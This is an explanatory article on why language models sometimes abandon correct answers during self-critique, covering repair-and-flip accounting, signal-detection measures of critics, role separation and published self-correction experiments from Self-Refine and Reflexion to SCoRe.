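# Why language models abandon correct answers when they critique themselves, and whether a separate critic helps

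## How self-correction works and how its gains and losses are counted

Self-correction is a way to improve the answers of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model answers a question, the same model or another one checks the answer, and a final pass rewrites it based on that check. The idea drew wide interest in 2023. It rests on the plausible hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one.

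A model that checks a correct answer sometimes replaces it with a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that on reasoning problems these losses could outweigh the gains from fixing wrong answers. Researchers have since disagreed about whether models can correct themselves unaided, and if so on which tasks. In response, many people who build AI systems assign the critique to a separate call, a separate session or a different model. It is hard to establish whether the separation itself helps, partly because "self-correction" covers several different procedures and partly because a single accuracy figure mixes gains with losses.

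### The loop

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement. The generator produces the answer, the critic judges it, and the reviser rewrites it after the criticism. One model often fills all three roles.

Suppose a model is asked how many pens remain after a teacher buys five packs of twelve and gives one pen to each of 47 pupils. The generator multiplies, subtracts and correctly answers 13. The model is prompted a second time to look over its answer and report any problems, and the critic objects that the teacher will need a pen too. When the model is prompted a third time, for a final answer in view of that objection, the reviser writes 12.

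These prompts are meant to let the reviser leave an answer unchanged. For example, the reviser's instructions in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) include the line "If the critique found no errors, maintain the original logic." That line protects the answer of 13 only if the critic reports no errors, and here it reported one.

The model never received any information about the true answer. Huang and colleagues named this setting intrinsic self-correction, in which the model reviews and revises its own answer using only its own abilities. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a retrieved document, the output of a tool or a person's comment. In the pens example, a calculator would be enough. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, checked the molecular formulas that four language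 models wrote against reference databases, and passed the correct formula back whenever a check failed. The error rate fell from 22% to 4%. When the models criticised their own work without the databases, the formulas hardly improved, and on another quantity, the formation energy of a material, the models made 55 correct answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones.

Cross-model review, in which a second language model comments on the first model's answer, is hard to classify. Huang and colleagues class it as external feedback, while Kamoi and colleagues treat correction across models separately. The separate category is more useful here because the second model has different training but usually no more evidence about the pens than the first.

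An oracle label is the true answer, which an experimenter uses to decide when the model should revise or stop. Here, the experimenter stops the loop at 13, before the critic can bring up the teacher's pen. Because correct answers are never revised, accuracy cannot fall. Kamoi and colleagues call such set-ups unrealistic, since someone who already has the answers has little use for the model.

### Four outcomes of a second pass

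Every question ends up in one of four groups. A right answer can stay right, or it can turn wrong, as the 13 did, which is called a flip. A wrong answer can turn right, which is called a repair. For example, if the generator had made a subtraction error and written 23, a good critic would have caught it and the reviser would have written 13. A wrong answer can also stay wrong. This group includes miscorrections, where the reviser replaces one wrong answer with another, such as 23 with 17. Miscorrections cannot happen on yes-or-no questions, because changing a wrong answer there always repairs it.

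Accuracy changes by the number of repairs minus the number of flips, divided by the number of questions. Published totals often give only the difference between repairs and flips. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that very different numbers of repairs and flips can produce the same difference. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. It started with nine wrong answers, so it may have repaired none and flipped eight, or repaired all nine and flipped seventeen. With oracle labels instead, the score rose from 191 to 195. The labels ruled out flips, so the model must have repaired exactly four answers.

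Even a full count can mislead if the scoring software fails to read some of the answers. A program that looks for a final number will mark an answer wrong if the model ran out of space before writing one. If the second attempt is readable and correct, the program records a repair, though the reasoning may not have changed. Likewise, it records a flip when a correct first answer is followed by an unreadable second one. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these formatting effects from real changes of answer. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, formatting accounted for more of the change in accuracy than real changes of answer did.

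### The accounting identity

Five quantities are enough to predict how a round of criticism changes accuracy, assuming that answers the critic doesn't flag are left unchanged. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong at the start. The detection rate d is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, and r is the chance that the reviser corrects a flagged wrong answer. The false rejection rate f is the share of right answers that the critic flags, and b is the chance that the reviser makes a flagged right answer wrong.

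A wrong answer becomes right only if the critic flags it and the reviser then repairs it, which happens with probability d·r. A right answer becomes wrong only if the critic flags it and the reviser then breaks it, with probability f·b. Adding up the two groups gives

error after revision = e(1 − d·r) + (1 − e)·f·b

Polat and colleagues state the identity in this form, using different letters. Other researchers combine the steps. Reitich uses a correction rate (d·r) and a corruption rate (f·b). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses a Critique Score (d·r) and a Confidence Level, the chance that a correct answer stays correct.

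The identity holds by definition on the sample that supplied the rates. In Polat and colleagues' data on molecular formulas, 22% of formulas were wrong, 82% of those were flagged, and 97% of the flagged ones were repaired. Leaving out the small loss term, these rates give 4.5% error after revision, compared with the 4% they observed. People most often forget b, which can be large. In *LEDGE* (2026), a study of self-correction in image generation, the critic sent 65 correct images to the editor, which spoiled 23 of them, so b was 35%.

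A critic with d = 0.6 and f = 0.2 catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. Paired with a reviser with r = 0.5 and b = 0.2, it forms a loop that repairs 30% of wrong answers (d·r = 0.30) and breaks 4% of right ones (f·b = 0.04). If the generator is right 90% of the time, then out of every 100 answers the loop repairs 3.0 of the 10 wrong ones and breaks 3.6 of the 90 right ones, so accuracy falls to 89.4%. If the generator is right 60% of the time, the same loop repairs 12.0 of the 40 wrong answers and breaks 2.4 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises to 69.6%.

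Nothing about the critic or the reviser changed between the two cases. The strong generator simply offers few errors to repair and many right answers to break. Revision pays when e·d·r exceeds (1 − e)·f·b, or, rearranged, when

(d·r) / (f·b) > (1 − e) / e

The left side is 7.5 for this loop. The right side, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is 1.5 at 60% accuracy and 9 at 90%. The two sides are equal at 88.2% accuracy. If the rates stayed the same from round to round, repeating the loop would move any generator's accuracy towards 88.2%, whether it started above or below that figure.

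The requirement for a net gain rises steeply as initial accuracy approaches 100%. Reitich points out that the ratio of right to wrong answers is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a self-correction loop that changes more than one in 19 right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted all four outcomes for a range of open models. Two rows of the results are useful to compare. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

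| Model and task | Accuracy before | Repairs | Flips | Share of wrong answers repaired | Share of right answers flipped | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The larger model repaired the same share of its errors and was far gentler with its right answers, and it still lost accuracy. (A start of 17.4% is very low for the smaller model on problems this easy, so some of its 381 repairs may be the formatting kind that Chen and colleagues describe.)

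Rates measured in one setting may not carry over to another, because they tend to shift with the generator. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the strongest model, right 94% of the time, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker ones corrected 27% and 29%. At those rates, the strong model breaks even only if it flips about 1% of its right answers or fewer. Rates also may not carry over to loops with no gate, in which the reviser rewrites every answer whatever the critic found. There d and f are both effectively 1, so the result depends on r and b. This may be why one of the weaker models in that study detected only 10% of its errors yet corrected 29%.

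### Better judgement or a different threshold

A critic can lower its false rejection rate in two ways. It can get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it can just object less often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out faint signals, separates the two. It treats the critic as weighing some amount of evidence that an answer is wrong and objecting whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and unrelated to the detection rate d, measures how far apart the evidence for wrong answers and the evidence for right answers lie. The criterion, c, is where the threshold sits between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which in the present notation are

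d′ = z(d) − z(f) and c = −½(z(d) + z(f))

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the critic flags right and wrong answers equally often. A high c means that it seldom flags anything. The usual word for a high criterion is "conservative", which is confusing here, because a critic that is conservative about objecting is lenient towards the work.

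The critic in the worked example has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. The table below shows the effect of changing first its threshold alone, then its sensitivity alone, with r and b unchanged.

| Critic | d | f | d′ | Net change at 90% accuracy | Net change at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.1 | −0.6 points | +9.6 points |
| Slower to object | 0.29 | 0.05 | 1.1 | +0.6 points | +5.2 points |
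| Quicker to object | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.1 | −4.7 points | +11.3 points |
| More sensitive | 0.88 | 0.20 | 2.0 | +0.8 points | +15.1 points |

A more reluctant critic turns the loss on the strong generator into a small gain but loses nearly half the gain on the weak one. Higher sensitivity improves the results for both. In theory, raising the threshold far enough lets any better-than-chance critic produce a net gain, because d shrinks more slowly than f. But Chen and colleagues note that the gain also approaches zero at very high thresholds, and they count a critic as useful only if some threshold yields a gain of at least one percentage point. At 90% accuracy, the critic in the table never gains more than 0.6 points.

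Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, shifted the threshold in this way with real models. They ran nine checks on each answer and compared three rules for sending it to correction: at least one check flagged an error, most did, or all nine did. Across the three rules, detection fell from 94.6% to 70.2% to 34.7%, and false rejection fell from 69.1% to 30.1% to 5.4%. These figures give d′ values of 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, so requiring eight more checks to agree barely improved discrimination. Under all three rules, the loop broke more answers than it fixed.

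An accuracy score does not separate a model's ability to discriminate from its bias towards one answer. Dong and colleagues tested whether models know when a task calls for a software tool. Two of the models scored 0.65 and 0.64, but one hardly ever used the tool and the other used it most of the time. A false rejection rate alone has the same limitation. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) argue that telling a sharper critic from one that is more reluctant to reject requires both correct and incorrect work. When they placed an earlier episode of checking and repairing in the critic's context, the criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording. No change in d′, which measures how well the critic tells correct work from incorrect, survived their statistical corrections, though their design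 was less able to detect one.

### What role separation changes

Role separation means giving the generator and critic roles to different calls, sessions or models. It can change one or more of four things.

The smallest change is to the role label, the tag in a chat transcript that marks text as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system. In the ordinary loop, the answer 13 is labeled as the model's. A developer can paste the same solution into a user message, which changes only the label.

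A critic's context is everything it can see. In a fresh context, the critic sees the question and the answer but not the conversation that produced them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this setup, which requires one additional session, and contrasts it with Self-Refine (2023), which keeps the answer, critique and revision in a single session.

The critic can also be a different model, more or less similar to the one that wrote the solution. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a model checking its own solutions, those of a larger or smaller model from the same family, and those of a model from another family.

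Finally, self-correction uses more compute than a plain answer. One round of Huang and colleagues' procedure takes three model calls instead of one. With the same three calls, the model could answer the question about the pens three times independently and settle on an answer by vote, a method called self-consistency that involves no criticism. A compute-matched comparison gives each method the same number of calls or tokens, so self-correction has to outperform voting as well as a single answer.

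A developer who sends an answer to another company's model in a new session changes the label, context, model and budget at once. If accuracy then rises, any of the four changes could be responsible. The new critic may be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or its threshold may happen to suit that generator.

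## The case that models cannot correct their own reasoning unaided

In March 2023 two groups published methods that seemed to let a language model improve its own work without further training. Seven months later Huang and colleagues reported that on reasoning problems the gains disappeared when the model had to decide for itself whether its answer was right. They also argued that some of the earlier gains came from outside information that had leaked into the process.

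### The optimism of 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model to draft, criticize and revise, with a separate prompt for each role. The feedback prompt contained examples of criticism that pointed to a particular passage and proposed a change. For a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, for instance, the model's feedback was that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2. The revision prompt included all the earlier drafts and comments, and the cycle ran up to four times. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. On dialogue, where judges chose between two replies, GPT-4's first drafts had a preference score of 25.4% and its refined replies 74.6%.

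Mathematics was the exception, with almost no gain. On grade-school problems, GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, ChatGPT rose from 74.8% to 75.0%, and the oldest model did not improve. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about 25% of its solutions were wrong. Even if every objection was justified, it caught less than a quarter of the errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain grew to five points or more.

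The second method lets a model attempt a task several times. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reported 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems on which GPT-4 alone scored 80%. It also reported gains of 22 points on simulated household chores and 20 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

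The loop needs a way to detect that an attempt has failed. For the programming tasks, the model wrote its own unit tests and a computer ran them. For HotpotQA, the software compared each answer with the correct one.

Shinn and colleagues checked how much the tests mattered on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own, 68% with both tests and notes, and 52% with notes but no tests. They say the model could not tell whether a program already worked, so it kept making "harmful edits". The drop from 60% to 52% is only four programs, but it is an early sign that reflection alone could make results worse, and it comes from a paper that promoted self-reflection.

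### What happened without the true answers

Huang and colleagues chose datasets on which other researchers had reported large gains, and removed the true answers from the correction loop. The loop used three prompts, and the one requesting criticism was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." They then repeated the criticism and revision in a second round.

The experiments used GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 questions on GSM8K and all 1,221 on CommonSenseQA, while the other models answered random samples of 200 from each. On HotpotQA, every model answered 100 questions. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, received a more neutral second prompt, which said that the answer might be correct or incorrect. The last column of the table shows the results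 of two rounds with an oracle label.

| Model and dataset | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | With oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
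| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

After two rounds without the label, accuracy was lower in all ten rows. Some of the losses are too small to mean much alone. GPT-4-Turbo got three fewer of 200 questions right on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5's drop of 1.2 points is close to the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.9 that Huang and colleagues measured for an earlier release of that model. The drops for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and for Llama-2 on both datasets are far too large to be due to chance.

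On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer 74.7% of the time after two rounds (its final accuracy was also 74.7%, by coincidence). It changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones, for a net loss of about 16 questions. Since it changed about a quarter of its answers, most of the changes either cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong answer with another. In one problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, which are sold at four for $5. The model first calculated correctly that he spends $75 in 30 days. On review, it calculated that a pack lasts two days, counted only 15 days of spending, and changed its answer to $37.50.

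GPT-3.5 changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA. Its accuracy fell by 37.7 points in the first round, so it must have abandoned about half of its correct answers, or more if it also fixed any wrong ones. Asked what a thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in, it first chose the correct answer, "puncture wound". It then wrote that fencers use blunted swords and switched to "competition". Huang and colleagues note that the wrong options in this dataset tend to be somewhat relevant to the question, so a model that has to find a problem can usually produce an argument for one of them.

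Huang and colleagues conclude that the models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". They infer this from which answers changed, without counting the critic's verdicts separately from the reviser's rewrites, so a poor reviser could account for some of the loss. Still, Madaan and colleagues' result on mathematics supports the conclusion. Their critic hardly ever objected and Huang and colleagues' critic objected often, yet neither loop made real progress on GSM8K. Both used versions of the same OpenAI model. In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues explain that they avoided an earlier release because it almost always judged its first answer correct. The releases seem to differ in how readily they object but to be equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The size of the losses in the table therefore depends partly on which release was used.

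A prompt that asks a model to find problems may lead it to invent some, so Huang and colleagues tried three more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. The wording that hurt GPT-4-Turbo least asked it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain. After two rounds, its accuracy had fallen by half a percentage point on each dataset, or one question in 200. With the same wording, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 41.5%. Careful wording could thus prevent nearly all the damage to the stronger model, but no wording improved accuracy.

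They concede that a longer search might find a prompt that helps on a particular benchmark. But they argue that such a search relies on human feedback or known answers, so the correction is no longer unaided, and that the same effort could go into improving the first prompt.

### How an oracle label produces a gain

An oracle label rules out flips, since only wrong answers ever reach the critic and the reviser. In the notation of the accounting identity, it sets the detection rate d to 1 and the false rejection rate f to 0. The error after a round becomes

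error after revision = e(1 − r)

This is lower than e if the reviser sometimes reaches the right answer, for whatever reason. The formula no longer includes the critic's judgement, which is what is in dispute. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA after two rounds of self-correction was 89.7% with the label and 41.8% without it.

In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues showed how little skill such a gain requires by replacing the reviser with random guessing. After a wrong first answer to a five-option question, four options remain, so a guess is right one time in four. If it fails, the next guess is right one time in three. Two rounds of guessing therefore correct half of all wrong answers, and four rounds correct all of them. Two rounds raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, just short of what it achieved by criticising itself, and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%, well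 above the 85.5% it achieved that way.

Guessing works less well on questions without answer options, so the critique needs a qualification here. Shinn and colleagues found that when a model retried the HotpotQA questions it had failed, it solved none of them without the notes but corrected some with them. However, the model retried only answers the label marked wrong, so the results don't show how many right answers the same procedure would have spoiled. When Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same 100 questions without the label, accuracy fell from 49% to 43%.

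The charge that such labels are unrealistic does not apply to programming, where a developer can run tests without already having the finished program.

### Instructions that arrive with the feedback

Gains can also appear because the first prompt was poor. One task in *Self-Refine* asked for text that used 20 to 30 given words, such as "vest", "snow" and "cupcake". The first prompt never clearly said that all the words had to appear, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. *Self-Refine* reported that with this loop, ChatGPT's coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67%.

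Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, telling the model to include all of the words, and coverage reached 81.8% in a single call. When they applied the original seven-call procedure to these better drafts, coverage fell to 75.1%. The model had originally left words out mainly because its instruction was incomplete, rather than because it failed to notice the omissions, and the second prompt supplied the missing part.

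Kamoi and colleagues turned this into a general test. In their view, a fair experiment starts from the best possible initial response, produced with all the information available to the later stages. They applied the test to the best-known claims of success and rejected four.

Two studies relied on the true answers. Kim, Baldi and McAleer's method, called RCI, left correct answers alone, so its results could not show whether the model would have changed them to wrong ones. *Reflexion* based its HotpotQA feedback on whether the model's answer matched the true one. The objection applies only to *Reflexion*'s HotpotQA experiment. Kamoi and colleagues accept the paper's programming and game results as correction with external feedback.

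The other two started from weak first drafts. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, had a model revise harmful replies, but nothing in the first prompt told it to avoid harm. The survey found that the first prompt for dialogue in *Self-Refine* listed "not interesting" and "not very engaging" among the desired traits of a reply. The feedback prompt then had the model score replies on how interesting and engaging they were. The survey also found a problem in a task that involved turning positive reviews into very negative ones. Some examples in the first prompt showed a very positive review becoming merely positive, while those in the revision prompt all went in the right direction.

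These flaws matter a good deal to the headline result. GPT-4's three largest gains in *Self-Refine* were 49 points on dialogue, 32 on reversing reviews and 30 on using the given words, and the critics faulted the first prompts for all three tasks. The revised replies may well have been better, but a user could have gotten much of the improvement with a sensible first prompt.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major work had shown a prompted model successfully correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions. Their conclusion does not prove that such self-correction is impossible. They note that most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including the negative ones, used simple feedback prompts, and they ask researchers who report failure to use strong prompts too.

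### Whether checking is easier than answering

Huang and colleagues begin by asking why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer in the first place. When the model critiques itself, it has the same knowledge and the same question as before, plus only its own answer and a request to review it. They reason that if the first prompt was good, the first answer was already the best one for that prompt, and further text can only pull the model away from it.

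The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Most people need some time to solve 3, 3, 8 and 8, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works. A first answer also depends partly on luck, because a model usually samples its words at random, and Huang and colleagues themselves found that a vote among several answers beats a single one. So the first answer is not always the best a model can do, and the puzzle does not rule out self-correction.

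A critic needs a way to check an answer other than answering the question again. The problems in Huang and colleagues' experiments offer little opportunity for this. The natural way to check the yogurt sum is to redo it, which brings a new chance of making a mistake. Checking "puncture wound" means weighing it against the other options, which was the original task. The case against self-correction is most convincing on questions like these.

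Kamoi and colleagues allow exceptions where checking an answer is easier than producing it. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model can take each name on its list and ask separately where that person was born. The Game of 24 and the task with the given words have a built-in test. They also accept that self-correction can work with reliable external feedback, such as running code, or in models that developers have trained for it, often on more than 100,000 examples. In all these cases the reviser revises well, so they identify feedback as the bottleneck. The Rust experiment in *Reflexion* fits that view, since adding tests turned a loss into a gain.

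These results all come from old models. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, all from 2023 or earlier, and the survey mainly covers research up to May 2024. Only a late addition to the survey mentions o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to recognise its own mistakes as it reasons. Some newer models do improve when they review their own answers, so the losses in the table don't reliably predict how a current model would perform.

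## The case that self-correction works under the right conditions

Defenders of intrinsic self-correction can accept the losses that Huang and colleagues measured but argue that the tasks offered no good way to check an answer, that the prompts pushed the models to change it, and that nobody had trained the models to revise. Researchers have since varied each condition. Choosing a checkable task makes a large difference and training also helps, while better prompt wording mainly prevents harm.

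### Tasks that allow a check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on tasks they chose because a second look might help. The clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and has to choose values that satisfy every clause. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking a proposed set takes only one pass through the list. The other tasks were three word games, the 23 kinds of puzzle in BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge.

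On SAT and the games, the model answered and then received a second prompt to review its answer and keep or revise it. On BBEH and HLE, a separate critique came between the answer and the second prompt. The table shows accuracy before and after the review.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6% → 65.0% | 75.6% → 93.6% | 78.6% → 92.7% | 60.7% → 82.9% | 97.0% → 100% |
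| BBEH, open answers | 17.0% → 25.7% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8% → 26.5% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| HLE | 9.5% → 12.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

(The last column shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH, but Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.) Including the games, scores rose in 31 of the 35 model-task combinations, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. On SAT, errors fell by about two thirds on average across the models.

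The next table gives repairs and then flips, as percentages of all questions.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 32.5 / 2.1 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| BBEH, open answers | 12.7 / 4.1 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 1.8 / 0.4 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 8.5 / 9.75 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 4.0 / 2.93 |
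| HLE | 9.0 / 6.0 | 11.0 / 8.5 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 15.5 / 8.5 | 10.56 / 9.32 |

The models changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of SAT questions, but on as many as 13.25% of BBEH questions. The HLE figures look moderate only because the models had few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 11% right and flipped 8.5%, about three quarters of its right answers. Four of the five models lost more than half of theirs. Accuracy on HLE still rose because there were so many wrong answers to correct.

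BBEH contains both checkable and uncheckable puzzles, so Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate each kind of puzzle for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it takes. The average gain rose with both ratings, with rank correlations of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. "Who owns the zebra?" logic puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. The pattern is loose, though, because the ratings placed the zebra puzzles in the less verifiable half, and the task rated most verifiable, matching brackets, gained only 3.1 points.

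In the game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words on the board and away from others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its clues, it changed 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs adjusting. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score rose, so frequent revision isn't harmful in itself.

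Some of these gains may fail Kamoi and colleagues' test of a fair first prompt. Only the second SAT prompt includes an instruction to check the clauses one by one. On the open-ended BBEH puzzles, the first prompt describes the model as a "precise short-answer engine", and only the later prompts include instructions to reason. The prompts don't reveal the answers, but a fuller first prompt might have produced part of the improvement in a single call.

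Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared 11 self-correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. For two of the methods, they measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired wrong answers (the correction rate) and flipped right ones (the misjudgment rate). In Chain-of-Verification, an intrinsic method, the model writes questions that test its draft and answers them itself. With this method, it repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and flipped 7.5% of right ones. It did better on both measures with RARR, which uses retrieved evidence as external feedback, repairing 47.1% and flipping 4.5%.

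Good correction rates can produce almost no gain when the model is already accurate. On HotpotQA, Chain-of-Verification repaired 52.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and flipped 6.7% of its right ones. But the model starts at 88% accuracy there, so by the accounting identity the net gain is about 0.2 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain is about 19 points despite worse rates (31.6% and 8.1%), because the model starts at 32%.

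Tie and colleagues also ran Reflexion with and without outside tools. Averaged across models, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.4 points with the tools and fell by 18.8 points without them. A single prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points, about as much as Chain-of-Verification did. But it lowered accuracy on five of the other six datasets. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, gained little from any added correction.

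### Neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) had earlier defended self-correction in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attributing its failures to the prompts. They compared three sets of instructions on six datasets. With the first, taken from Huang and colleagues, the model had to find problems with its answer. With the second, it had to judge whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided the words "correct" and "incorrect", and the model had to verify that it had given "the most appropriate answer". The table gives average accuracy.

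| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

For three of the four models, the wording determined whether accuracy rose or fell. The gains from neutral wording were about one point or less. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions. Huang and colleagues also found an effect close to zero with neutral wording, a loss of half a point for GPT-4-Turbo, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions.

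Liu and colleagues also recommended a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its likeliest output. If a model gives probability α to the verdict "this answer is right", then at temperature T it delivers that verdict with probability

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

With α = 0.7, the model gives its less likely verdict 30% of the time at T = 1, about 16% of the time at T = 0.5, and never as T approaches zero. That verdict can trigger a needless revision. GPT-3.5 corrected itself less well at higher temperatures, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Liu and colleagues think this is because GPT-3.5 usually stated its verdict before justifying it, whereas GPT-4 reasoned first, which left less of the verdict to chance. A temperature of zero helps only if the likelier verdict is right, so it can't improve a critic that judges badly.

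One of their smaller experiments suggests that the gains come from reasoning before answering. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without reasoning, and 75.92% after a review in which it reasoned before giving a verdict. It also scored 75.92% when the first prompt asked for reasoning, so the review here was only a slower way to get the model to reason before answering.

### Training a model to revise

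Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash which answers to change on MATH, a set of competition problems. Before training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it tried to correct itself.

They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. One set of examples contained the model's own successful repairs, and another paired its wrong solutions with right ones. They also tried adding cases in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The last row of the table shows their eventual method, SCoRe. Repairs and flips are percentages of all problems.

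| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repairs | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful repairs, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong and right solutions paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong and right solutions paired, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
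| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

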